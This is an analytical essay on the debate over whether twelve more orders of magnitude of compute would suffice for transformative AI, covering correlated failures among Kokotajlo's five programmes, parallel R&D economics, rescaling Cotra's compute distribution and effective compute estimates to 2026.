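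Kokotajlo argued for the missing step in his exchange with Carlsmith. He first extended the trends in what larger models can do as straight lines on a graph, which already led to impressive systems. He then added abilities that had begun to appear as models grew, such as learning a new task from a few examples or applying what they learned on one task to another. He expected these abilities to become stronger and new ones to appear, giving the systems a broader range of abilities than the trends alone suggest. He admitted that he had never written the argument out to his own satisfaction and might be overrating it.

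Carlsmith replied that the trends were uneven. He cited DeepMind's study of its language model Gopher, which found that size helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Models have since become extremely good at mathematics, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed a great deal to that. This progress shows that general pessimism about neural networks and mathematics was wrong, but it doesn't show that Kokotajlo's straight-line trends would have been enough.

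By the end of the exchange, they agreed that the scaling trends would probably continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude, but they still disagreed about what would follow. Kokotajlo described the open question as whether the resulting models would be APS-AI or would only predict text at a human level and answer multiple-choice tests at a superhuman level. nostalgebraist had raised the same doubt, and it helps explain why two people who expected similar training results gave 65% and 80%.

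### Large numbers and earlier eras

Carlsmith also worried that the post relied on the feeling that a trillion is a lot. Kokotajlo replied that to him a trillion was "just a number", and that he had written the sketches because it meant nothing until one could see what that much compute could do. The compute estimates illustrate this reasonably well. They show that 10^35 FLOP is enough for only a few hundred years of evolution at nature's own rate, but for billions of years of simple brain simulation.

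Carlsmith posed a more demanding test by asking whether the same method would have made people in earlier eras just as confident, and wrong. Kokotajlo thought not, because they would have had no scaling trends to extend. He expected that leading AI researchers in 2010, given a description of Amp(GPT-7), would have doubted it could produce grammatical English and might have wondered why its size mattered. By 2015, a very perceptive observer could have noticed that larger models were better. Kokotajlo also pointed out that the 2020s were unusual because models were approaching the size of the human brain.

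He also replied that compute for AI grew by only one or two OOMs per decade before 2010, and that he expected five or six per decade later. This explains why the method would not have predicted AI soon, but it is irrelevant to whether twelve OOMs would have been enough.

The test can be run roughly for 2010. Training compute on the trend fitted by Sevilla and colleagues was then about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so twelve more OOMs make 2 × 10^26, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. If algorithms became three times more efficient in each of those 15 years, a run of that size with 2010 techniques would be equivalent to only about 10^19 FLOP with 2025 techniques, less than a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Such a run would almost certainly not have been transformative.

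The calculation is crude, because the threefold rate comes from more recent models and may not apply to earlier ones, and because researchers with five years and a trillion times more compute might have discovered better methods much sooner. But it suggests that a confident yes in 2010 would have been a mistake. Whether twelve OOMs are enough depends on the starting point, so a high probability for 2020 has to rest on what was special about that year: the scaling laws, the abilities GPT-3 already had, and perhaps the comparison with the brain.

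## What the failure of one route says about the others

Suppose a project spends 10^35 FLOP on one route and does not get transformative AI. This changes the outlook for the other routes in three ways:

- The failure is evidence about facts on which several routes depend, which usually lowers the chance that the others work.
- The failed route can no longer get there first. If any route succeeds, it will be one of the others, so each of them is more likely to be the first to produce transformative AI.
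- The people and money behind the failed route become available, which may improve the chances of the rest.

These changes are easy to mix up because a route can become less likely to work and, at the same time, more likely to be the first to succeed. Moving people between routes can affect whether anyone succeeds within five years, but it cannot change how much compute a route needs, so the failure bears on whether C ≤ 10^35 only as evidence.

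### What Carlsmith's 40% already includes

Carlsmith gave training on long tasks a 40% chance of working if multimodal scaling fails. The estimate appears in his reply to Kokotajlo's review of his report on power-seeking AI, published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021). The figure is lowered because, he explained, the failure of scaling would make him more pessimistic about 2020 techniques in general and about forecasts that centre on compute.

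Carlsmith did not give the figure before lowering, but his numbers determine it up to one unknown. Let q be the chance that training on long tasks works in a world where multimodal scaling works. Its overall chance is then:

0.35 × q + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.35q + 0.26

| q | Overall chance for training on long tasks | Effect of learning that scaling failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | Rises to 40% |
| 0.4 | 40% | No change |
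| 0.9 | 57.5% | Falls to 40% |

With q = 0, at most one of the two routes can work. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that a problem in basic science sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Projects may then be negatively correlated, so that the failure of one raises the others' chance of success. With q = 0.4, the routes are independent.

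Carlsmith says the failure would lower his estimate, which rules out both of these cases. The 0.9 is an assumption, but it is reasonable because if a scaled-up multimodal model is already an APS system, extra training on long tasks would probably produce one too.

The chance that at least one of the two routes works is 61% in every row, because the calculation uses only the 40%. Treating the overall 57.5% as independent of scaling and combining it with the 35% would give 72%, which is 11 points too high.

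### An example with a shared cause

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that three routes, A, B and C, all depend to some extent on one assumption, such as that neural networks keep improving as they grow. The assumption holds with probability 0.7, and the routes are otherwise independent.

| Route | Works if the cause holds | Works if it does not | Overall | After A fails | After A and B fail |
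|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 59% | – | – |
| B | 80% | 10% | 59% | 34% | – |
| C | 50% | 30% | 44% | 37% | 32% |

Route A has a 41% chance of failing. The chance that A fails and the cause holds is 14% (0.7 × 0.2), so A's failure lowers the probability of the cause from 70% to 34% (0.14 / 0.41). B's chance of working is then 0.34 × 0.8 + 0.66 × 0.1, or about 34%. C's chance drops much less because C depends less on the cause. C was initially the least likely of the three to work, but is now slightly more likely to work than B.

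All three routes fail 18% of the time:

0.7 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

If the routes were independent with the same overall chances, all three would fail only 9% of the time. The gap widens with more routes. Five routes like A would give a 99% chance of at least one success if independent, but only 82% with the shared cause. Most of the remaining chance of failure comes from cases where the shared cause does not hold, and adding a few more routes of the same kind helps little in those cases.

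The example also shows that A's failure can make B more likely to be the first route to succeed while making it less likely to succeed at all. Suppose that the routes that work would finish in the order A, B, C. Before A's outcome is known, B has a 14% chance of being first, since A has to fail and B has to work. Once A has failed, that chance rises to 34%. But B's chance of working falls from 59% to 34%, and the chance that at least one route works falls from 82% to 55%.

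The estimate for B depends heavily on why A failed. If engineers find that networks kept improving and A failed because of its own flaw, B's chance rises to 80%. If they find that networks stopped improving, it drops to 10%. The 34% is a weighted average of these two cases, for someone who knows only that A failed.

A failed attempt at a route is also weaker evidence than proof that the route cannot work. Suppose that engineers fail 30% of the time even when route A is workable. A failed attempt at A then lowers B's chance from 59% to 47%, while proof that A cannot work would lower it to 34%.

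In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recounts that US officials on the atomic bomb project at first supported five ways of making fissionable material, and that the apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two most promising, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the production plant in November 1942. Yet low-income countries later came to prefer the centrifuge. The failure was much better evidence about what engineers could build in 1942 than about what centrifuges could do.

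### What the real routes have in common

The table gives rough judgments of how much each of Kokotajlo's programmes depends on four facts that could link their fates.

| Programme | Larger networks keep improving | Skill at short tasks carries over to long ones | Enough data from people | A good simulator or automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amp(GPT-7) | Strongly | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
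| OmegaStar | Strongly | Strongly | Partly | Strongly |
| Neuromorph | Strongly | Partly | Little, apart from the brain scan | Partly |
| Crystal Nights | Little | Little | Little | Strongly |
| Skunkworks | Little | Little | Partly | Strongly |

The scaling laws are the main link between Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar. If performance stopped improving with size well before 10^35 FLOP, both would probably fail.

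Carlsmith thought Neuromorph's success was almost entirely correlated with that of the neural network routes, because brain scanning with 2020 technology would add almost nothing useful to what ordinary networks already provide. The state of brain scanning in 2020 supports his view. If the correlation is complete, including Neuromorph adds nothing to the chance that at least one route works.

Neuromorph might still be the only route to succeed if brain-like networks learn from much less experience than ordinary ones, as Helm-Burger believes. A data shortage that stopped Amp(GPT-7) would then not stop it. But OmegaStar makes much of its own data by playing games, so it could also succeed in some of those cases.

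Fewer routes share the risk from horizon length. If long horizons are unavoidable, OmegaStar's chance of success falls most. Amp(GPT-7) is partly protected because it splits long tasks into short calls, and Crystal Nights is hardly affected because the estimate for evolution already assumes very little feedback per lifetime.

A failure caused by a shortage of text would tell us the least about the other routes. Public text runs short at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, so if a language model stopped improving there, we still wouldn't know what more compute could do with fresh data. OmegaStar's chance should then fall only a little. It also benefits from human text, but the existing stock might be enough.

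Four routes that otherwise look unrelated, OmegaStar, Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and the search in Amp(GPT-7), all need realistic simulators to test what they produce. If researchers could not build them, all four would be less likely to succeed, and a trillion times more compute would not necessarily help. But the routes need different kinds of simulator, so Skunkworks could have an excellent simulator of airflow even if nobody could simulate a company.

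Estimates of the brain's computation are another shared cause of failure. Carlsmith worried that his exercise did not track this kind of uncertainty across routes, and he credited Cotra's model with handling some of it by repeatedly drawing random values for uncertain quantities. If matching a human brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s rather than 10^15, and the number of parameters rises in proportion, Cotra's formula multiplies the compute needed to train a brain-sized network by about 4,000. The hundredfold increase in FLOP/s also cuts the number of ten-year chimpanzee lives that 10^35 FLOP can simulate from a trillion to ten billion. OmegaStar and Crystal Nights both become less likely to fit the budget, although only OmegaStar depends on the scaling laws.

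The systems of 2026 are more closely linked than the 2021 sketches, because the leading agents, agent teams and program searches all start with a pretrained language model. Someone who counts them as separate successes counts much of the same evidence several times.

### Kokotajlo's independence assumption

In his revised estimate, Kokotajlo gave the scaling routes a 15% chance of failing and the other routes a 30% chance, and treated the two failures as independent. Dasgupta and Maskin complain that earlier economic models of research also assumed independence between projects. They find this assumption as unsatisfactory as the opposite extreme, perfect correlation.

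Kokotajlo avoids part of the problem by putting Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar, which share the most causes, in one group with a single probability of failure. He should have put Neuromorph there too. But most of his 70% for the other routes comes from Crystal Nights, which is the most likely to be independent of the others because it does not rely on the scaling laws.

Crystal Nights isn't fully independent of the scaling routes. Like them, it needs good environments, and errors in the brain estimates would affect it too. Its most favourable version also starts from something about as smart as a chimpanzee, which OmegaStar might supply. If OmegaStar fails badly, Crystal Nights may lose that head start.

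Suppose, then, that the other routes fail 60% of the time when the scaling routes fail, instead of 30%. The chance that everything fails doubles:

0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

Kokotajlo's total before deductions falls from 95.5% to 91%. If the other routes always failed along with the scaling routes, the total would be 85%. Assuming independence therefore adds at most 10.5 points to the total.

The correction for correlation should probably be smaller than the full gap, because the 15 points Kokotajlo then subtracted already cover part of the risk from problems that could defeat many routes at once. Assuming that the routes are independent makes his total somewhat too high, but this is a smaller weakness than the 70% he gave to routes with so little evidence behind them.

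### Moving people and money to other routes

Economists have studied how to divide effort among uncertain projects since at least the 1950s, when the US Air Force was deciding how many competing designs to fund. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The search for transformative AI easily meets the first two conditions. It may also meet the third, since the version of OmegaStar with a network 300 times smaller takes only 10^32 FLOP.

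The alternative is to try one project at a time and switch after a failure. Scherer compares the two strategies using Nelson's example of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a design that is quick and cheap to finish.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype, then finish it whatever the result | $90 million | 58 months |
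| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Trying one route at a time saves money but takes longer. In the 2021 hypothetical, researchers have plentiful compute but only five years, so they should start several routes at once. If they turned to OmegaStar only after GPT-7 had failed, they might have two years left to learn how to train it.

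A mixed strategy can reduce this problem. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants to be 95% sure of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest plan runs 6 projects in the first round, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. The sponsor puts more effort into the remaining projects after each failed round, just as people expect resources to flow from a failed AI route to the others.

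But this plan assumes that a failure doesn't lower the chances of the remaining projects. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the field is workable, in which case each project has a 10% chance of success, and a 50% chance that nothing will work. At the start, each project still has a 5% chance, but all 60 together have only a 50% chance of producing a success, compared with 95% if they were independent. After six failures, the chance for the next project drops to about 3.5%. No schedule can raise the overall chance above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the projects can succeed.

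The same limit applies to routes A and B in the earlier example. Suppose researchers get a workable route going within five years 60% of the time, and A's former staff would raise this to 80% for B if they joined it. Before A's failure, B's chance of succeeding in time is 59% × 60%, or 35%. Afterwards it is 34% × 80%, or 27%, so the extra people recover only part of the loss. Even if they made success certain whenever B can work, B's chance would be only 34%. They could raise it further only by inventing a method that 2020 techniques did not include, which would help within the five years but would not change C.

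Competition affects how much there is to gain from moving people. Dasgupta and Maskin model two research teams in which the winner takes the whole reward, while society benefits only from the better of the two results. If each team has the same chance p of success and their results have correlation ρ, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

p + (1 − ρ) × p × (1 − p)

If two projects each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% if they are independent, 52% if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, and 40% if they are identical. A team that tries something different makes it more likely that one project will succeed where the other fails. Society gains from this, but the team isn't rewarded for it, so both teams choose projects that are too similar.

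If AI companies behave this way, a serious failure would affect most of them at once, and few experienced teams would be working on alternatives. But the alternatives would have had less attention than they deserved, so the first few hundred researchers to move might make unusually fast progress. This is the best reason to expect a large benefit from freed resources, though it is stronger for neglected routes than for those that people tried and found inadequate.

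### What might follow a stall in language models

*Pathways to short TAI timelines* (2025) considers what could happen if the scaling of AI systems ran into serious limits. It describes seven ways in which transformative AI might still arrive by 2035. Two assume that scaling continues without a serious bottleneck. The other five either start from a bottleneck or do not rely much on scaling:

- Rising Tide: AI products attract money, which developers reinvest in more compute until progress resumes.
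- New Spark: AI systems that can do AI research keep progress going at its existing rate.
- New Engine: such systems speed progress up, even from a point far short of transformative AI.
- LLM Hybrid: researchers combine language models with symbolic reasoning or new ways of learning.
- Intelligent Network: many systems with narrow abilities work together and are transformative as a whole.

The report argues that this variety of mechanisms should raise our confidence in short timelines, because if one slows down, another could take over. A reader asked whether seven "plausible" mechanisms together make short timelines "likely". The author agreed that numerical forecasts would help, and described a first attempt at a model that was extremely sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

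Shared causes make the reader's objection stronger. Rising Tide needs AI products good enough to attract large investments. New Spark and New Engine need systems that can already do much of the work of AI researchers, and New Spark also needs those systems to be fairly close to transformative AI when the recovery begins. LLM Hybrid is still built around a language model. Four of the five recoveries therefore depend on how far language models get before they stall. An early stall would leave other approaches with far fewer useful tools and much less money than a late one.

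When more training stops helping, developers could give models more compute while they run. The report treats this as a second way of scaling that works only if the bottleneck is something other than physical compute, since a shortage of chips would block both training and running models at larger scale.

*Beyond the AI Hype*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, credits new approaches with overcoming apparent limits to scaling. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning fit this description, but both build on a pretrained model. Their success is evidence that another approach can take over after a successful route slows, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if language models had stopped improving at the level of GPT-3.

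If language models stall, how much they help the other routes depends on which abilities they lack. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a forum post, predicts that scaling language models will end short of AGI, with systems that are "monstrously capable in some ways" but perhaps still unable to come up with a new idea. Such systems could write the code and run the experiments for a different route, but people would have to choose the direction. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly expects that, even if AI progress slows significantly, developers could make gains by finding new ways to integrate AI systems and turn them into products.

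Most of these recoveries would not raise the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough with 2020 techniques. Rising Tide gets past the bottleneck by buying more compute, which a fixed budget rules out. New Spark, New Engine and any hybrid that needs a new way of learning rely on AI systems to discover new techniques. Intelligent Network fits the conditions best, but it is close to Amp(GPT-7), so a forecaster who has already counted Amp(GPT-7) should not add much probability for it.

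For real companies, a stall might also reduce funding for every route. Carlsmith pointed out that investors may need to see impressive results before they pay for much larger training runs, and that those results may not appear until someone has spent a great deal. Investors disappointed by language models might leave AI altogether instead of funding the next idea. This matters less in Kokotajlo's story, because the compute arrives whether or not anyone is willing to pay for it.

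## What an estimate at 10^35 FLOP implies for smaller budgets

No company is likely to have 10^35 FLOP for a training run soon, and Kokotajlo never expected one to. The estimate matters because a compute requirement distribution covers every budget, including smaller ones. Someone who raises the probability that C ≤ 10^35 has to move probability from values of C above 10^35 to values at or below it. If some of it moves to budgets that companies might reach within a decade, such as 10^29 FLOP, that person should expect transformative AI sooner.

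In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret at first missed this step and took the argument to need twelve more OOMs soon. They doubted that this was possible, because most of the hardware progress in Cotra's forecast seemed to need technologies that did not yet work, and because bandwidth grows far more slowly than processing speed. They suggested that the original post could lengthen some readers' timelines if the most convincing designs for transformative AI needed more compute than anyone would have.

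### Rescaling Cotra's distribution

Kokotajlo replied that his argument works inside Cotra's forecast, which combines a distribution for C with projections of how fast compute grows and how fast algorithms improve. Let E(t) be the effective compute of the largest training run that anyone can afford in year t, counted in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Then:

P(transformative AI by year t) = P(C ≤ E(t))

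Cotra's median for C is about 10^35 FLOP, and her median date of about 2050 is roughly when E(t) reaches that level. Kokotajlo keeps her E(t) and changes only the distribution for C. If the probability at 10^35 FLOP is 80% instead of 50%, and the curve below that point keeps its shape, the probability at every smaller budget is multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Cotra's 15% by 2036 becomes 24%, and her 30% by around 2040 becomes 48%, so the new median is close to 2040. Kokotajlo's own calculation put it in the late 2030s.

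Raising the estimate at 10^35 FLOP could change the shape of the probability curve. Kokotajlo acknowledged that someone could put all the extra probability between 10^32 and 10^35 FLOP, which would leave the near-term chance of transformative AI unchanged. He and the reviewers mostly discussed whether that would be reasonable.

### What an expensive plan says about a cheap one

Shimi admitted that he had misread Kokotajlo, who had written that most of the probability should lie "by the 10^35 mark", not "at" it. But he still saw no reason to raise the probability at 10^29 FLOP. He argued that if someone shows how to make a product with 10^12 dollars, that gives us no reason to be more confident that 10^6 dollars would be enough, because if the plan worked with 10^6 dollars, its author should have described it that way.

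Kokotajlo answered with another comparison. Suppose you hear that a bridge is being built near his home town and guess that it will take between 10^2 and 10^9 tons of steel, then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You should rule out the largest amounts and spread their probability over the remaining ones, including the smallest. If the eight powers of ten were equally likely at first, and only the four from 10^2 to 10^5 remain, the chance of 10^2 or 10^3 tons doubles from 25% to 50%.

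The comparison works for someone who learns only that 10^35 FLOP is enough. But Kokotajlo's readers also learn about particular designs, and he named two ways this could matter. First, his choice of twelve OOMs instead of six might itself suggest that six are too few, although he had a separate reason for choosing twelve, which was to avoid writing something close to a set of instructions. Second, his calculations for Crystal Nights are probably evidence that a version with only six extra OOMs would fail.

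### Two coins and approach X

Another reviewer, apparently Joe Collman, used a game to show why spreading the ruled-out probability proportionally can be wrong. Someone tosses two fair coins, x and y. If x lands heads, you score 1. If x lands tails, you score 2 if y is heads and 3 if y is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that y is heads, which rules out a 3. Spreading its 25% proportionally over the other scores would give 67% for 1 and 33% for 2, but the right answer is 50% each, because y is independent of x and so seeing it can't change the chance of scoring 1.

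Kokotajlo pointed out that the usual rule still gives the right answer if we list all the outcomes:

| x | y | Score | Before | After seeing that y is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Tails | Tails | 3 | 25% | 0% |

Seeing y rules out half of the ways to score 1 and the only way to score 3. The question for AI is whether an argument that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough also rules out some of the ways six might have been enough.

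Collman's other example is closer to the real case. In it, an approach X has a 20% chance of being viable. If it is, transformative AI takes at most five extra OOMs, and if it isn't, five are almost certainly too few. There is also a 30% chance that at least 13 OOMs are needed. Then you learn that a different approach, Y, has a 95% chance of being viable and would take at most twelve. Most of the 30% has to move to twelve OOMs or fewer, but Collman saw no reason for any of it to go to X. Rescaling the other probabilities proportionally would raise X's 20% to about 27% (he wrote 26%).

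Kokotajlo asked why ruling out an alternative to X was not evidence for X. The answer depends on what exactly you learn and on how the approaches are related. To simplify, suppose that Y turns out to be certainly viable:

- If X and Y are independent, the chance of X stays at 20%, and the whole 30% goes to the range from six to twelve OOMs.
- If X is a cheaper version of Y and cannot work unless Y does, the chance of X rises to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%.
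- If you learn only that twelve OOMs are enough by some route or other, the chance of X also rises to 29%, whether or not the approaches are related.

Proportional rescaling is right when the small budget would succeed through a smaller version of the same designs, but not when it would succeed through something unrelated. A smaller OmegaStar is a good example of the first case. Success at both sizes would depend partly on the scaling laws, so an argument that the large version would work should raise confidence in the small one.

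Collman guessed that about 80% of his probability of success with fewer than four OOMs came from powerful combinations of techniques he had not thought of, and only 20% from straightforward scaling. Kokotajlo's post argues for straightforward scaling, so it should affect only that 20%. If that part rises by a factor of 1.6 and the rest stays the same, the total rises by 12% instead of 60%, for example from 10% to 11.2%. Collman warned that he had made up these figures on the spot.

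### Where the exchange ended

Kokotajlo restated the objection with two unknowns: whether new ideas arrive soon, and whether current methods scale. Suppose transformative AI would need fewer than seven extra OOMs of compute with new ideas. Without them, it would need seven to twelve if current methods scale and more than twelve if they don't. An argument that current methods scale then works like the second coin. It rules out the cases above twelve, but also the cases below seven in which new ideas arrive and current methods don't scale. Kokotajlo accepted the logic but not the assumption that current methods would need at least seven extra OOMs, since he thought they might be enough at any point from one extra OOM upwards.

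The restatement also mixes the question of how large C is with the question of when transformative AI will arrive, which a fixed budget is supposed to separate. Later ideas bring the date forward without lowering C, whereas the unexpected combinations Collman had in mind do lower C if they use techniques that already existed. The objection is therefore stronger against a forecast of dates, since both can bring the date forward.

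Collman gave another reason to expect only a small rise in probability at low budgets. If current methods scale unusually well, six OOMs may be enough, but in that case he had already put little probability above twelve, so there is little to move. If they scale less well, there is more to move, but hardly any of it should go below six. But evidence that twelve OOMs are enough also makes it more likely that methods scale unusually well, because that is the case in which we would most expect such evidence. The rise at low budgets should therefore be somewhat larger than he allowed.

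Collman and Kokotajlo eventually agreed to estimate, for each k, how likely the post's argument would be to look convincing if k OOMs were the true requirement. Collman thought this likelihood was no higher than average for k = 1, since one OOM would be enough only if something radically unexpected happened, and that it was higher for k = 8. Kokotajlo thought it was highest for the smallest k, because an argument that twelve OOMs are enough is only slightly weaker for eleven, and slightly weaker again for ten. The argument should therefore also count against requirements just below twelve.

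Collman agreed, and added that a reader who thinks nine OOMs would almost certainly be enough should give much less probability to needing nine to twelve. Even then, he thought the probability of needing five to eight OOMs might well rise proportionately more, for some people, than that of needing one to four. He was confident only that the probability of needing six or fewer should rise, but by less than full rescaling implies. Kokotajlo said they were repeating the same arguments and suggested a call.

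Collman has since argued, on his LessWrong comments page (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*), that even if Cotra's method is sound, it estimates an upper bound and not a median. If so, the true requirement is probably well below 10^35 FLOP, even if one rejects Kokotajlo's five programmes.

### The smoothness argument

Kokotajlo had a separate argument, which does not depend on how anyone revises an earlier estimate. Someone who gives 80% at +12 OOMs but wants to keep the chance of transformative AI in the near term low has to fit most of the 80% between +7 and +12. He drew the most reasonable distribution of this kind that he could. It gives 1% to the hypothesis that one more OOM is needed, 2% to two more, 3% to three more, and so on up to 12%:

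1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21%

1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78%

Even this reluctant forecaster gives a 21% chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough. The distribution also looks strange above +12 OOMs (10^35 FLOP). Kokotajlo set aside 2% for the possibility that not even repeating evolution would work, which leaves 20% for other requirements above +12. If the curve fell as gently as it rose, that side would need 66%. With only 20%, it has to fall about three times as fast and reach zero at around +16, or 10^39 FLOP, a hundredth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Kokotajlo questioned why anyone would think a requirement of eleven OOMs so much likelier than one of thirteen, when both are so far from anything people have experienced.

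Shimi thought a steep fall after +12 OOMs made sense. If a project has used 10^35 FLOP and failed, something fundamental is probably wrong, and one more OOM is unlikely to fix it. That is a fair reason to expect little from the thirteenth OOM, but it applies to earlier ones too. Yet in Kokotajlo's drawing, the chance that the next OOM will be enough rises from 7% after five have failed to 35% after eleven have failed. Shimi would need to explain why each failure makes the next OOM more promising up to +12 and much less promising immediately afterwards.

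Proportional rescaling has the same fault. Raising Cotra's total from 50% to 80% multiplies the probabilities below 10^35 FLOP by 1.6 and those above it by 0.4, which creates a fourfold drop at the budget Kokotajlo happened to ask about. A smoother curve would have to start falling earlier, which would move probability towards smaller budgets.

How much the estimate for smaller budgets moves is less certain. Only two of Cotra's hypotheses put much probability below 10^29 FLOP. The lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%. The short-horizon hypothesis has a weight of 20%, but its median is 10^31, so less than half of that falls below 10^29. Her total at 10^29 is therefore no more than about 15%, or 24% at most after rescaling. Kokotajlo thought the first six orders of magnitude should have about as much probability as the next six, which implies about 40% by 10^29. He also offered a weaker version,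 in which someone with 80% at +12 orders of magnitude should have at least 50% at +9 and about 25% at +6. Cotra's rescaled distribution nearly satisfies the weaker version, but the 40% needs further reasons. Kokotajlo said he had some, but they were not the subject of his post.

A smooth distribution is also only a default for people who know very little, so a specific theory can justify a peak. For example, someone convinced that a brain-sized network needs a horizon of several hours should put most of their probability near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the requirement Cotra's formula gives. But the five programmes are no reason for a peak at 10^35. GPT-7, OmegaStar and Neuromorph all come out close to the budget because Kokotajlo made them large enough to use it up.

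### The programmes at 10^29 FLOP

Kokotajlo wanted people to debate a version of OmegaStar with only six extra OOMs. Would it be much less likely to work, or would the reasons for and against be about the same? The earlier calculations give a rough answer for all five programmes:

| Programme | With 10^35 FLOP | With 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Amp(GPT-7), training only | 3 × 10^16 parameters, 6 × 10^17 tokens | 3 × 10^13 parameters, 6 × 10^14 tokens |
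| OmegaStar, all 30,000 games | 10^15 parameters | 3 × 10^9 parameters |
| Neuromorph, simple neurons | 30 billion brain-years | 30,000 brain-years |
| Crystal Nights, ten-year chimpanzee lives | A trillion | A million |
| Skunkworks | Million-fold finer computation and a million designs | One or the other |

The estimate for the language model route falls least when the budget shrinks. Training a model with 10^29 FLOP takes only slightly more text than people have put online, and without new data, raising the budget from there to 10^35 barely improves the model's predictions. A forecaster who is confident that 10^35 FLOP is enough because of language models should therefore keep much of that confidence at 10^29, though the search over bureaucracies would have to be far smaller.

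A smaller budget weakens the case for OmegaStar more. Its brain-sized network takes 10^30 FLOP to learn a single game, so at 10^29 the project has to use a network about 33 times the size of AlphaStar, or far fewer games. That is still an interesting experiment, but it loses the comparison with the size of the human brain, which was one of Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting the original to work.

At 10^29 FLOP, Crystal Nights, the simulated evolution route, is close to hopeless, because a million lives is only one generation of the population assumed in the earlier estimate of 240 billion lives for the human line. Any probability at 10^35 that comes from this route should mostly disappear at 10^29. That need not lower Kokotajlo's estimate much, since his scaling routes alone gave him 85% before deductions, but he would still have to show that those routes need much less than 10^35 FLOP.

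Asking the same question at 10^41 FLOP would test the upper end of the distribution. That budget covers a full rerun of evolution, and Cotra gave it a 90% chance of being enough. A forecaster who gives 80% at 10^35 and 90% at 10^41 believes that a million times more compute adds only ten percentage points. That is consistent if the remaining doubt is about missing ideas, but harder to defend if it is about brain size or horizon length.

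### Carlsmith's 25% and the date it implies

Carlsmith at first rejected the smoothness argument. He took Kokotajlo to be claiming that anyone's probability at +6 OOMs must be at least half of their probability at +12, which would suggest an even spread over the twelve OOMs. After Kokotajlo drew the graphs, Carlsmith accepted something close to the argument as applied to someone who gives 80% at +12. He gave 65% himself, so he could put more probability above 10^35 and had less need for a peak just below it.

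Carlsmith gave a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough, which leaves 40% for the next six orders of magnitude and 35% for everything beyond. Kokotajlo adjusted Cotra's curve to sketch a smooth one through these points, with a 10% chance that even fifty extra orders of magnitude would fail with 2020 ideas, and thought the result looked reasonable. Carlsmith's 25% is higher than proportional rescaling would give, since Cotra's figure is at most 15%, and multiplying that by 0.65/0.50 gives less than 20%.

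Carlsmith put the chance of APS-AI by 2030 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Kokotajlo said the difference hardly mattered for decisions. Carlsmith thought it could well change what people should do, especially if AI is much more dangerous when it arrives early.

Kokotajlo later put Carlsmith's numbers into Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which simulates growth in spending, chips and algorithms, and got a median of 2033. A rough calculation makes this plausible. On a straight line between 25% at 10^29 FLOP and 65% at 10^35, Carlsmith's distribution reaches 50% at a little under 10^33 FLOP, almost ten orders of magnitude above the models of 2020. To reach that level by 2033, effective compute would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year, less than half the recent rate of twelvefold. The probability would then have to rise from Carlsmith's own forecast of 20% by 2030 to 50% three years later,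 which is possible in Davidson's model because partly automated research speeds up further progress.

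## How the estimates compare with AI in 2026

By late 2026 the largest AI training runs had probably reached about 10^30 FLOP on the 2020 scale. In orders of magnitude, that is a little over halfway from GPT-3 to Kokotajlo's budget. The plausible range is wide, about 10^29 to 10^32, because nobody knows exactly how much compute better software has saved since 2020.

### Effective compute since 2020

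The conversion multiplies a run's physical compute by a yearly software gain a, once for each of the t years since 2020:

effective compute = physical compute × a^t

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It came out in 2025, so t is about five. With a threefold gain each year:

5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The developers of the best models of 2026 have not published their training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. One more year at both rates gives 2.5 × 10^27 × 3^6, or about 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP.

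The threefold gain has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is much less certain. He found published estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

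| Yearly software gain | Grok 4, after 5 years | A run five times larger, after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^30 |
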